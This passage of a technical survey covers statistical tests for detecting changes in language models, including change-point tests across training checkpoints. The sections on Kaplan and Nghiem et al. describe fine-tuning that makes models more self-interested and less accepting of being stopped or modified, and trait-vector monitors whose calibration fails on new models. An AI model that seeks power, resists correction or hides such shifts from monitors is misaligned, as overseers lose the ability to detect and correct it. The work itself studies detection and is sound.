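The standard error is 0.015, so t is −0.07 / 0.015, or about −4.7, which is very strong evidence against the exact null. But the 90% interval is −0.07 ± 1.645 × 0.015, or −0.095 to −0.045, which lies inside the tolerance. The patching effect has changed, but by little enough that the researcher can keep using the finding. With a tolerance of 0.09, the finding would have failed, so a researcher who picks the tolerance after seeing the interval can get either answer.

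This calculation treats the 400 prompts as independent. Suppose instead that the researcher wrote 40 templates and filled each in ten ways, and that the differences have an intraclass correlation of 0.2, meaning that 20% of their variance lies between templates. Pairing does not remove this variance, because fine-tuning may affect the templates differently. The variance of the mean grows by a factor known as the design effect:

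1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8

The 400 prompts then provide about as much information as 143 independent ones. The standard error rises to 0.025, and the 90% interval widens to −0.111 to −0.029. The researcher can still reject the exact null but can no longer certify stability. There isn't good evidence of a relevant change either, since most of the interval lies inside the tolerance.

| Prompts | Standard error | 90% interval | Within ±0.10? |
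|---|---|---|---|
| 400 independent prompts | 0.015 | −0.095 to −0.045 | Yes |
| 40 templates, 10 prompts each | 0.025 | −0.111 to −0.029 | No |
| 40 templates, unlimited prompts each | 0.021 | −0.105 to −0.035 | No |
| 76 templates, 10 prompts each | 0.018 | −0.100 to −0.040 | Only just |

The lower rows assume that the mean and the variances stay the same. The researcher needs more templates. Writing more prompts from the same 40 would never be enough, because the differences between templates would remain.

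The researcher can average the differences within each template and run an ordinary t-test on the 40 averages, which avoids having to estimate the intraclass correlation. The correction is needed only if the templates represent a wider population of sentences. If the finding is explicitly limited to those 40 templates and doesn't extend to other wordings, variation between templates is not sampling error, and the interval narrows to about −0.092 to −0.048.

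### Calibrating a test on known changes

Before relying on a test like this, a researcher would want to know that it finds no change when nothing has changed and that it detects real changes. Kaplan checked both for a measure of output quality in which an AI judge rated answers from 1 to 7. Two sets of answers from the same unmodified model to 220 prompts differed by only 0.05 points on average, well within the noise. Storing the weights in 4 bits changed quality by less than 0.3 points, the tolerance Kaplan had set beforehand. Storing them in 3 bits lowered quality by 0.5 points on English prose and 1.1 on multi-step maths problems.

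A month later, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) adapted the method to changes in a model's behaviour. The experiments used two open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason at length before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which does not. Thirty questions tested for self-interest, such as whether a model would accept more access than its task required, and another 30 tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each question had six paraphrases. Another 35 were plainly harmful requests. A separate model classified each answer as aligned or not, and the main measure was the percentage of aligned answers.

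Kaplan produced changes of known strength by fine-tuning the models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The baseline was a model fine-tuned on correct answers to the same questions, which separated the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning in general. This baseline was important because fine-tuning on correct answers also weakened refusals. Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points.

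For the null test, Kaplan asked each model every question twice. Across 40 combinations of model, fine-tuning and settings, the 95% interval for the difference on self-interest excluded zero in two cases, the number expected by chance. The paraphrases were far from independent, with design effects of up to 3, so Kaplan calculated the intervals by resampling whole questions. The classifier contributed only 2% to 16% of the noise, and most of the rest came from randomness in the models' answers. Adding questions would therefore help much more than improving the classifier.

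Kaplan also calculated the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. In the worked example above, that is a change of 0.042 with independent prompts and 0.070 with clustered ones. On the self-interest questions, it was about 3 percentage points for Qwen with reasoning on and between 6.5 and 11 for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off. The test was much less sensitive on the harmful requests, where the smallest detectable change was between 11 and 23 points.

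The reasoning model gave the most surprising results. The table shows, in percentage points, how far the rate of aligned answers on self-interest fell below the baseline.

| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

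Qwen seemed almost unaffected with reasoning on until 90% of the training answers were harmful, but the same weights gave steadily worse answers with reasoning off as the harmful share rose. In a separate experiment with the model trained on 75% harmful answers, just 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, cutting the fall from 21 points to 5, even though the reasoning was usually unfinished.

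Misaligned reasoning was followed by an aligned answer in fewer than 2% of replies, so the model was apparently not planning harm in its reasoning and then giving an acceptable answer. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning and so mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning can restore the influence of the original safety training. Kaplan did not test these explanations against each other.

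At a harmful share of 75% with reasoning on, the 90% interval for the change ran from −2.9 to +0.9 points, inside a tolerance of 5. The evidence of stability is weaker than this suggests, because Kaplan chose the tolerance as a formal bound only after taking the measurements. The two models also ran on different server instances, which could shift results by up to about 3 points, and the interval doesn't account for this. At a harmful share of 25% with reasoning off, the interval ran from −9.2 to +0.3. That change would not be significant in an ordinary test, but a fall of 9 points is still plausible.

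### Monitoring trait directions

Kaplan also examined the models' internals, using a method developed from persona vectors. A persona vector is a direction in activation space for a character trait such as sycophancy. Researchers compute it much like the refusal direction, but from responses that do and do not show the trait. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) presents an automated version that needs only a written description of the trait. Adding the "evil" vector to a model's activations made it write about unethical acts, which is evidence that the direction affects behaviour rather than merely correlating with it. Anthropic proposed tracking activations along such directions to detect personality changes during training or during a conversation.

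Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, turned this into a detector of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as giving bad medical advice makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They used seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each trait they wrote five system prompts that encouraged it and five that discouraged it, paired each with 30 questions, and took the difference between the average activations as the direction d, scaled to length 1. They did this once, on the model before fine-tuning. At each later checkpoint k they averaged the activations over 115 neutral prompts, giving h̄ₖ, and computed

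drift along d = h̄ₖ · d − h̄₀ · d

where h̄₀ is the same average before fine-tuning. The seven drifts then went into a statistical model that predicted the rate of misaligned answers.

The researchers fitted these predictors on four fine-tuning datasets and tested them on three others, using four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Of 468 test checkpoints, 217 gave misaligned answers more than 6% of the time. The monitor missed 1.8% of those and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the rest. A single persona vector for "evil" missed 3.7% and raised false alarms on 25.5%. Seven random directions missed 43.9%, so the choice of traits mattered. But the monitor rarely gave advance warning. In 24 training runs that became misaligned, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four.

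This monitor is a classifier rather than a test of whether anything changed. Nghiem and colleagues chose its threshold to separate harmful from harmless fine-tuning. Testing the null hypothesis of exactly zero drift would have been of little use, because harmless fine-tuning can also move the activations. On another dataset, they fine-tuned each model on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same prompts. Llama's activations moved 72% as far with the harmless answers as with the dangerous ones, but its predicted rate of misalignment was only 21% as high. The monitor could distinguish the two versions because it used the pattern across all seven traits as well as the distance.

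Its calibration transferred less well. The main experiments used LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights instead, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. A version calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, and recalibrating it on that model reduced the misses to 16.4%. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned before the monitored training began, and recalibration did not make it reliable on them. A developer who switches to a new model or training method would need to validate the monitor again before relying on it.

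Kaplan used the code from Nghiem and colleagues to measure the same seven traits in the models fine-tuned on medical advice. In Qwen, the power-seeking measurement rose steadily with the share of harmful answers. At a 75% share, both this measurement and the drop in aligned answers with reasoning off had reached 71% of their values at 100%. With reasoning on, the same model's answers were indistinguishable from the baseline, so testing only those answers would have missed a large internal change. Kaplan took the internal measurements from the prompt, before any reasoning, so they reflect what the model had learned and do not predict its answers after reasoning.

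They also responded to much more than harm. In Qwen, training on correct advice alone shifted the power-seeking reading about twice as much as the additional shift from harmful answers, yet the model's own answers did not become more self-interested. A shift in a reading after an update is therefore weak evidence of harm unless it can be compared with the shift from a matched harmless update.

Using more prompts would not have made the readings much more precise. Resampling the 115 prompts changed them by only 1% to 3%, but two models fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits. The 20% figure is rough because it comes from only three pairs of training runs.

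## Finding an unknown point of change during training

Researchers often don't know in advance at which step of a training run to test for a change. Suppose a researcher measures one attention head's patching effect at 20 checkpoints, and it averages 0.10 over the early ones and 0.40 over the late ones. The effect may have jumped at a single step, changed several times or risen steadily. Economists have tests for each of these possibilities, but the tests assume data quite different from those a training run produces.

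### The classical tests

The CUSUM test, short for cumulative sum, checks whether a model's prediction errors start to lean in one direction. Brown, Durbin and Evans introduced it in 1975, building on work that Page published in 1954, according to a short history in *Detecting Structural breakpoints in natural gas and electricity wholesale prices* (2024). The analyst predicts each observation from a regression on the earlier ones alone, and scales the errors so that they all have the same variance if nothing changes. The test adds up these scaled errors, w, and divides by s, the estimated standard deviation of the regression's errors:

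Wₜ = (wₚ₊₁ + … + wₜ) / s

The sum starts at p + 1 because a regression with p coefficients needs p observations before it can make a prediction. If the coefficients are constant, W behaves like a random walk around zero. After a break, the errors tend to share a sign and W drifts away from zero. The analyst rejects stability if W crosses either of two straight lines, which start at ±0.948√(n − p) and widen to three times that distance by the last observation. The test wrongly rejects stability about 5% of the time when the data are stable. It is best at detecting an early shift in the average level, because the errors then have time to accumulate. It can miss a change in slope that makes some predictions too high and others too low.

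In 1960, Richard Quandt proposed running the Chow test at every candidate date and keeping the largest F. This method suits a single abrupt break, and the date with the largest F is the estimated break date. Analysts usually exclude the first and last 15% of the observations, because a break there would leave one of the two fits with too little data. The largest of many F values tends to be bigger than one at a date chosen in advance, so the ordinary critical values are too low. Donald Andrews worked out the right distribution in 1993. With one coefficient and the usual trimming, the 5% critical value is about 8.7, compared with 3.84 for a known date in a large sample. An analyst who searched over dates but still used 3.84 would find a break in stable data roughly a third of the time.

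These critical values come from large simulations, as Anatolyev notes, and mistakes are easy to make. In *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, a decade after the original tables, Andrews (2003) reported that one set of values was too small and gave false alarms 8.4% of the time instead of 5%.

For several breaks, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron (1998) look for the set of dates that gives the smallest total RSS. There are about 650 million ways to place five breaks among 154 observations, but only about 12,000 possible segments between breaks. Their method fits a regression to each segment once and then builds up the answer by dynamic programming:

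best RSS up to t with m breaks = smallest value, over all s, of (best RSS up to s with m − 1 breaks + RSS of the segment from s + 1 to t)

To decide how many breaks there are, they test m + 1 breaks against m, again with special critical values. The software described in *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (2026) uses the ordinary F distribution for this step, even though it has already picked the best-fitting dates, so it will tend to report too many breaks. Machine-learning researchers more often use PELT, a fast algorithm that minimizes a similar total plus a fixed penalty for each break. PELT returns dates without a p-value, and the number of dates depends on the penalty.

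The remaining test is for gradual drift. Nyblom proposed it in 1989 and Hansen extended it in 1992. In a regression with a constant, the residuals e sum to zero over the whole sample. Estima, a maker of econometric software, explains that their partial sums shouldn't stray far from zero either if the model is stable. For a model that contains only a constant mean, the statistic is

Sₜ = e₁ + … + eₜ

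L = (S₁² + … + Sₙ²) / (n × (e₁² + … + eₙ²))

The 5% critical value is about 0.47. The test has good power when a parameter wanders a little at every step. It requires no candidate dates, but for the same reason it does not estimate when the change happened.

### How a training run differs from an economic series

The open Pythia models have more checkpoints than most. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) lists 154 for a single run: step 0, the powers of two up to 512, and then every thousandth step up to 143,000. The usual 15% trimming would exclude the first 23, so the largest-F test could not detect any break before step 12,000, including the formation of induction heads at around step 2,000.

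That paper instead used 19 of the checkpoints, spaced roughly evenly on a log scale of training steps. Trimming then removes only the first three, up to step 128, but few observations remain. The choice of scale also affects what counts as abrupt. A change that lasts from step 1,000 to step 4,000 covers four of the 19 checkpoints and looks gradual, but on a linear plot of all 143,000 steps it looks like a jump near the start.

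Neighbouring checkpoints are also not independent, because they share almost all their training history and researchers usually measure them on the same prompts. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further checkpoint, the variance of a long average is three times what the standard formula gives, and F is about three times too large. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that Andrews's critical values worked poorly when explanatory variables were highly persistent or the error variance changed over time. They recommend a wild bootstrap, in which the analyst randomly rescales the residuals to create many artificial series that contain no break, then records the largest F in each. This performed well in a wide range of simulations.

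Finally, the checkpoints usually come from one run, and a network with another seed might have changed at a different time or not at all. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, examined this for heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia. The strongest such head emerged at around step 1,000 in almost every run, and the curves for different seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99. But the heads appeared in different places, so the time at which this kind of head forms generalizes to other seeds much better than its location. Trott dated the onset by when attention began to rise quickly, averaging over a range of thresholds, and did not test for a break.

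### A straight line with a "break" in it

Many measurements rise or fall through much of training, and this is a serious problem for the tests. Take the values 1, 2, 3, …, 20, one per checkpoint. They lie on a straight line, so there is no date at which anything changes. If a researcher fits a constant mean to them, the mean is 10.5 and the RSS is 665. Splitting the series in the middle gives means of 5.5 and 15.5, with an RSS of 82.5 in each half. The F statistic is

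F = (665 − 165) / (165 / 18) = 54.5

This is also the largest F over all dates. The other tests reject too:

| Test | Value for the straight line | 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM at the last observation | 16.8 | 12.4 |
| Largest F | 54.5 | about 8.7 |
| Nyblom–Hansen | 2.0 | about 0.47 |

The Bai–Perron method would then split each half again. Dividing the values 1 to 10 in the middle gives an F of 25, above the critical value of about 10 for a second break. The tests correctly show that a constant mean describes the data badly, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network reorganized itself at checkpoint 10.

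The remedy is to add time to the regression, so that the null hypothesis becomes a straight line with a constant intercept and slope. The researcher then also needs new critical values, because the largest F statistic and the Nyblom statistic have noticeably different distributions when the explanatory variables trend, as Hansen (1992) showed in *Tests for Parameter Instability in Regressions with I(1) Processes*.

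A trend term also makes real breaks harder to find. If the true series is flat for ten checkpoints, jumps, and is flat for another ten, a fitted straight line explains 75% of the variation that the jump creates. The jump therefore has to be about twice as large to give the same expected evidence as in a model without a trend.

A straight line may not be enough, since training curves usually bend. One straight line through the series 1, 4, 9, …, 400 has an RSS of 17,556, while separate lines for the two halves have a total of 1,056. This gives an F of 125, even though the series is a smooth curve with no break. The researcher could fit a more flexible curve, but it would absorb even more of a real jump. The researcher could also analyse the change from each checkpoint to the next. This turns a straight trend into a constant, but it also reduces a lasting jump to one unusual value and doubles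 the variance of independent noise.

*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) used the simplest form of detrending, subtracting a straight line from a measure of how similar the agents' texts were. PELT then found 12 change points in the result. Some of these may come from curvature that the straight line did not remove, which PELT alone cannot distinguish from real shifts.

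### Change points in real training runs

Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, searched for the moment when a small language model learned to distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They trained the model on 100 million words and tested it on 67 types of grammatical rule, with 1,000 pairs of sentences for each. At every saved checkpoint, they computed the gap in log perplexity between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, which is negative if the model gives the grammatical ones higher probability. The average gap was negative both early and late in training for 34 types, only late for nine, and in neither period for the other 24.

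They then dated the separation with two methods. Their version of CUSUM takes the average gap before and after each checkpoint and picks the checkpoint where the two averages differ most. It has no critical value, so it would return a date even for pure noise. It also lacks the usual weighting. For a split after observation i, the standard statistic in *Automatic Change-Point Detection in Time Series via Deep Learning* (2022) is equivalent to

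Cᵢ = √(i(n − i) / n) × |mean before − mean after|

The square root corrects for the noise in an average of very few observations. With 20 checkpoints, the unweighted difference is more than twice as noisy when one side has a single checkpoint as when each side has ten, so the method favours change points near the first and last checkpoints. For about a third of the types learned early, it picked step 350, the second checkpoint saved. These could be real early changes, but the method gives no way to check.

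The other method, from a software library called ruptures, often gave different dates from CUSUM. For the nine types learned late, the average date was step 20,367 with CUSUM and step 6,994 with ruptures. The ruptures dates listed for individual types take only five values, from 3,450 to 9,750, possibly because the library considers only every fifth observation by default. The individual dates do not look reliable, but the finding that many errors appear early and persist still holds because it is based on the signs of the averages.

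In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) compared the whole distribution of a model's output over several checkpoints before a candidate point with the distribution over several checkpoints after it, and looked for peaks in the difference. This avoided the need to choose a metric. As a check, they applied the method to prompts asking whether a number was larger than 42. For an instruction-tuned Mistral model, the difference peaked at 42, as expected. In Pythia's training, some peaks appeared for many prompts at once and coincided with rapid changes in the distribution of the weights. But different prompts gave different transition times, so a training run may not have a single transition point.

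Hu and colleagues (2023) divided training runs into phases with a hidden Markov model. In this model, a run is in one of a few unobserved states at each checkpoint, each state has typical values of several training metrics, and the run moves between states with fixed probabilities. Unlike the Bai–Perron method, the model allows a run to return to an earlier state, and fitting it to several runs together makes their phases comparable. PolyPythias (2025) applied this approach to training runs of the smaller Pythia models with different seeds, and reported that abilities generally emerged at similar stages, although a few runs differed substantially.

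*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) followed the neurons that Pythia-410M uses for subject–verb agreement. In most runs, the model learned the behaviour first and then concentrated it in fewer neurons. In those outlying runs, the mechanism spread out again exactly when the PolyPythias researchers had reported setbacks. One of these runs recovered a compact mechanism by the end of training. The match is good evidence that the reported dates reflected something in the network, because others had published them before they were compared with this internal measurement.

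Another measure, the local learning coefficient (LLC), describes the shape of the loss around the current weights. The LLC is λ if the volume of the region of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks in proportion to ε^λ as ε gets smaller. For two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the loss is w₁² alone, w₂ has no effect, so the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is ½. A low LLC therefore means that the weights can change in many ways without affecting the loss much. Researchers estimate the LLC by randomly sampling nearby weights.

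According to Barez and colleagues, the estimated local learning coefficients (LLCs) of transformers change at points during training that match known events, such as the formation of particular structures. But the LLC is a property of the whole network, so a change in it does not identify which circuit or feature changed.

The average loss can hide changes in particular abilities. Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) split each example's loss into parts that correspond to different directions of movement in the weights, then grouped examples with similar histories. Some groups matched concepts that the model learned abruptly, at times when the average loss showed no such change. Because the grouping already searches these histories for patterns, a break test on the groups would need fresh examples.

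Overlapping data can also make a series appear to have a break when it has none. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, studied benchmark scores for models released over several years, adding models in order of release and recalculating the share of variance explained by one common factor after each addition. A CUSUM test located a change in early 2024, with a p-value of 0.004 from 10,000 random reorderings. But Krakauer warns that successive values share all but one of their data points and that the reordering test does not distinguish a trend from a break. In a simple running average of independent values, the averages of the first 10 and first 11 values have a correlation of 0.95. Random reordering destroys this correlation, so even an ordinary smooth series looks exceptional compared with the shuffled ones. Smoothing a patching effect over several checkpoints before testing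 it would create the same problem.

### Sharp curves and smooth components

Even a real break in a measurement may come from the choice of metric rather than an abrupt change in the model. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many abilities that seemed to emerge suddenly in larger models had improved smoothly. For example, suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right independently with the same probability. As that probability rises from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9, the chance of a completely correct answer rises from 3% to 11% to 35%. A researcher who scores only complete answers would see a sharp late rise, even though the probability per token rose steadily.

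Barez and colleagues accept that this explains some cases but not all. Other researchers have found sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the losses on individual examples and in internal representations. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports five training runs of a small model in which several metrics changed together at steps 230 to 250. The paper argues that this rules out a metric artefact, which seems too strong because the metrics all describe the words in the model's output and could easily change together. Their agreement is still better evidence than any one metric, but it does not show that the network's internals changed equally abruptly.

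Gradual changes in many components can also produce an abrupt change in behaviour. Suppose ten heads each add the same amount, c, to the log-odds of the right answer, which start at −5. If c grows from 0 to 1, almost half of the improvement happens between 0.4 and 0.6, where the probability of the right answer rises from 27% to 73%. Singh and colleagues (2024) found a related pattern in controlled experiments, where many heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour and their combined effect produced a sharp transition. A researcher who tested one of those heads for a break at the date of the behavioural change might correctly find none, so Nyblom and Hansen's test would be more suitable.

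Some individual components change quickly. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) traced one attention head in a model with 160 million weights. The head placed 0.9% of its attention on an item's second mention at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000. The researchers chose the head from the finished model, so it had to become active at some point, but not necessarily within a thousand steps. In a larger model, the corresponding head reached 72% at step 3,000 but fell to 34% by the end of training. A change-point model with one break and a constant mean on each side would describe this second history poorly.

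### Tests on interpretability measurements

No published study appears to have run the CUSUM test with its proper boundaries, the largest-F test, the Bai–Perron method or the Nyblom–Hansen test on a circuit, feature or probe across checkpoints. *The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) comes closest, applying PELT to a measurement derived from probes. Rahbar trained a probe at every layer to read grammatical and other linguistic properties, plotted accuracy against depth and fitted an S-shaped curve. The index is the curve's steepness, which is high if the information becomes readable within a few layers. Rahbar expected the index to jump when induction heads formed and then to keep rising.

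PELT, applied to 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M, placed a break at step 256, well before induction heads form. The average index was 39.6 before the break and 66.0 afterwards, but one of the ten later checkpoints, step 1,000, had a value near 300, the maximum the fitting procedure allowed. The other nine average about 40, the same as before the break. From step 4,000, most values were between 10 and 30, lower than at the start. Rahbar suspects that the peak is an artefact of fitting curves to noisy accuracies from only 200 sentences per task. PELT found no break in Pythia-1.4B, although its index fell from as high as 291 early in training to almost zero from step 4,000 onwards. These results are therefore weak evidence of any change in how the models process language.

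In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) tracked explanations during fine-tuning instead of pretraining. An attribution method scored how much each input word influenced the model's answer. "Drift" was one minus the rank correlation between the scores from successive epochs, or passes through the training data. Dhayalkar defined stabilization as the earliest epoch at which drift, averaged over that epoch and the next, was no higher than the run's median drift. In all 24 runs, the explanations stabilized at epoch 3.

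The definition makes this result almost inevitable. Each run had five epochs, which gave four drift values, for epochs 2 to 5. If drift falls steadily, the median of these values equals the average for epochs 3 and 4, and the average for epochs 2 and 3 is higher. Any steadily falling curve therefore "stabilizes" at epoch 3, whether drift drops to nearly zero or barely declines. The drift curves may still be informative, but the stabilization epoch adds no information to them.

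For a more convincing test, the researcher would fit a smooth curve to the measurements, simulate many runs around it with realistic correlation between checkpoints, and calculate the largest F in each. If the largest F from the real run exceeded 95% of the simulated ones, that would be evidence of a change more abrupt than the curve. The researcher could then add jumps of known size to the simulated runs to learn how large a break the test can detect. Repeating the measurement on other seeds would show whether the timing of the break is typical of the training method or specific to one run.

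### Evidence for early warning

Developers would benefit most from a test that detected an internal change before the behaviour changed. Internal changes do sometimes come first. Small networks learning modular arithmetic can memorize the training examples long before they suddenly start to answer new ones correctly. Researchers who worked out the final algorithm found that its circuit had grown gradually between those two points. In some language models, attention patterns that follow syntax appeared before performance on a grammar benchmark improved.

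Barez and colleagues caution that nearly all of this evidence is retrospective. Researchers studied the finished mechanism, designed a measure of it and then applied the measure to earlier checkpoints, so they already knew that the ability would appear and what its circuit would look like. The false-alarm rate is also unknown, because the studies started from successful cases and nobody has counted the runs in which a similar internal change occurred but no new ability followed. Researchers have likewise matched the LLC to known transitions but have not yet used it to predict one.

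In a prospective test, the researcher would fix the measure and the alarm rule before training, then record both missed transitions and false alarms. Monitoring during training also needs stricter thresholds than a single test at the end, because each new checkpoint is another chance for a false alarm. Nghiem and colleagues came closer to this standard when they tested a trait monitor on new fine-tuning datasets, but the monitor rarely raised the alarm before the behaviour changed.

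## When there are more dimensions than observations

The tests in the last two sections work on one number at a time or on a regression with a few coefficients. An engineer who doesn't know what an update might have changed may want to test everything at once, such as all 4,096 activations at a layer or every coefficient of a probe. With 1,000 labelled prompts for each of the two checkpoints, the denominator of the Chow statistic has 2,000 − 2 × 4,096 = −6,192 degrees of freedom, so the test is undefined. A regression with more coefficients than observations can fit the data perfectly, so every residual is zero in both the separate and pooled fits, and F is zero divided by zero.

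Comparing the average activations fails as well. The usual method is Hotelling's T², which extends the t-test to several variables:

T² = [n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)] × (x̄ − ȳ)′ S⁻¹ (x̄ − ȳ)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the average activations on the two checkpoints, and S is the pooled covariance matrix. Ouyang, Peng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Random Projection Tests via Cauchy Combination for Two-Sample Mean* that S has no inverse if the number of dimensions p exceeds n₁ + n₂ − 2. With 2,000 prompts, there are at least 2,098 independent directions in which the sample does not vary, and computing T² would require dividing by those zero variances.

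### Problems with moderately large samples

Running more prompts makes the tests possible but not necessarily good. Suppose the activations are independent and all have a true variance of 1, so that the variance is 1 in every direction. In a large sample of n prompts, the variances along the sample's own principal directions spread out between

(1 − √(p/n))² and (1 + √(p/n))²

With 8,192 prompts and 4,096 activations, the estimated variances range from about 0.09 to 2.9 when every true variance is 1. T² divides by these estimates, so it gives a difference along the direction with the lowest estimate almost 12 times too much weight. If the data are normal, the critical values account for this, but the test loses power.

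*The bootstrap, covariance matrices and PCA in moderate and high-dimensions* (El Karoui and Purdom, 2016) reports simulations with 1,000 observations. The largest sample variance was 17% too high even with ten dimensions. With 500 dimensions, the bootstrap overstated the sampling variance of this estimate by a factor of up to 60.

Critical values can also be wrong. Many probes are logistic regressions, which predict the probability that a prompt is harmful. Sur, Chen and Candès (2017), in *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression*, generated 4,000 observations of 1,200 variables and assigned the labels at random, so no variable had a real effect. The standard test statistic for each coefficient was about 1.5 times as large as it should have been, so a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time would give them about 11% of the time. If there are more than half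 as many variables as observations, some plane almost certainly separates even random labels perfectly, and the best-fitting coefficients are infinite. A probe on 4,096 activations would therefore need more than 8,192 prompts to avoid this problem. Engineers keep coefficients finite with fewer prompts by penalizing large coefficients, but the standard p-values do not apply to penalized fits.

The usual remedies for awkward data do not solve the problem either. El Karoui and Purdom (2016), in *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, tested bootstrap confidence intervals for a single coefficient in a linear regression. When the method resampled residuals, its 95% intervals missed the true value 10% to 15% of the time at p/n = 0.3, and about 20% of the time at 0.5. The residuals are too small because the regression has fitted part of the noise. Resampling whole observations gave intervals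 so wide that they were nearly useless. Jochmans (2018), in *Heteroskedasticity-robust inference in linear regression models with many covariates*, explains that the robust variance formulas behind the Wald test are also biased when there are many regressors. One common version, HC3, is at least conservative, according to *Inference in Linear Regression Models with Many Covariates and Heteroskedasticity* (2015).

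### Projecting onto a few directions

The simplest solution is to choose a direction, such as the refusal direction or the coefficients of an existing probe, before looking at the new data, and to project every activation onto it. Each prompt then gives one number, and the engineer can use paired differences and tolerances as before. The number can also come from the model's output, and the test can compare whole distributions instead of averages. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. *You've Changed* (2025) applied this test to simple properties of a model's text, such as the proportion of words with more than six letters, and could distinguish the output of different language models.

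A projection measures only the part of a shift that lies along the chosen direction. If the average activation moves by one unit at 60° to the direction, the projection moves by 0.5, and at 90° it doesn't move. Unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 1/√4096, or 1/64. This may be why seven random directions worked so poorly as a monitor in the experiments by Nghiem and colleagues.

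Using more random directions helps. An analyst can project the activations onto k of them, with k smaller than the number of observations, and calculate T² in the smaller space. If no direction has an extreme variance, the squared size of the shift shrinks by a factor of roughly k/p, so 100 random directions preserve about 2% of it. The result also depends on which directions the analyst happens to draw. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeat the test with B sets of directions and combine the p-values:

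T = average of tan(π(0.5 − p_b)) over b = 1, …, B

combined p-value = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

For example, p-values of 0.001, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 give T = 79.6 and a combined p-value of 0.004. The four tests use the same data, but the formula stays accurate for small p-values if the data are normally distributed. This approach is best for dense changes, which affect many activations. It can miss a change that affects only a few, so Ouyang and colleagues add a separate component to detect such changes.

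In high dimensions, the principal components calculated from a sample can be almost perpendicular to the true ones, according to *De-biased sparse PCA* (2018). They are therefore not necessarily a safer choice than random directions.

When a change is sparse, an analyst can learn the projection direction from the data. *High-dimensional changepoint estimation via sparse projection* (Wang and Samworth, 2016) considers a sequence of vectors whose average changes in a few coordinates at an unknown date. The ideal direction is the change itself. To estimate it, Wang and Samworth calculate the weighted difference between the averages before and after every possible date, which gives a table with a row for each coordinate and a column for each date. Without noise, every row would have the same shape, scaled by how much its coordinate changed. They shrink every entry towards zero, which removes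 many of the small ones, and then find the single direction that best accounts for the rest. They project the original vectors onto this direction and look for the date with the largest weighted difference.

The test used 500 simulated vectors with 1,000 coordinates, of which 30 changed. The table shows the size of the shift, in standard deviations of the noise, and the average angle between the estimated and true directions.

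| Size of shift | Angle with shrinkage | Angle without |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76° | 83° |
| 1 | 62° | 77° |
| 2 | 34° | 57° |
| 5 | 10° | 35° |

At a shift of 2, the projection captures about 83% of the change with shrinkage and 54% without. At 0.5, both estimates are poor.

A direction learned from the same data used for the test will fit some of the noise and exaggerate the change. In their proofs, Wang and Samworth learn the direction from the odd-numbered observations and locate the change with the even-numbered ones. In practice they recommend using all the data for both steps, but their aim is to estimate when the change happened. An engineer who wants a valid p-value after a known update should learn the direction on half the prompts and run the paired test on the other half, keeping all prompts from the same template in the same half.

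A change in one concept would probably spread over many units but only a few SAE features, so SAE features may suit the method better than units. However, the theory assumes normally distributed noise, which SAE features do not have because they are zero on most prompts.

### Penalized regression

A change in the relationship between activations and labels needs a regression, not just a comparison of averages. The lasso makes this possible with more coefficients than observations by adding a penalty that sets many of them to exactly zero:

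cost of a segment = ½ × RSS + λ × (|θ₁| + … + |θₚ|)

*The Lasso for High-Dimensional Regression with a Possible Change-Point* (2012) calculates a lasso objective for each candidate date and selects the date with the lowest value. The software package *fastcpd* (2024) uses the cost function above to search for several breaks. These methods assume that only a few coefficients matter in each period. A probe that spreads its weight over thousands of activations violates this assumption, even if an update changes only five of its coefficients.

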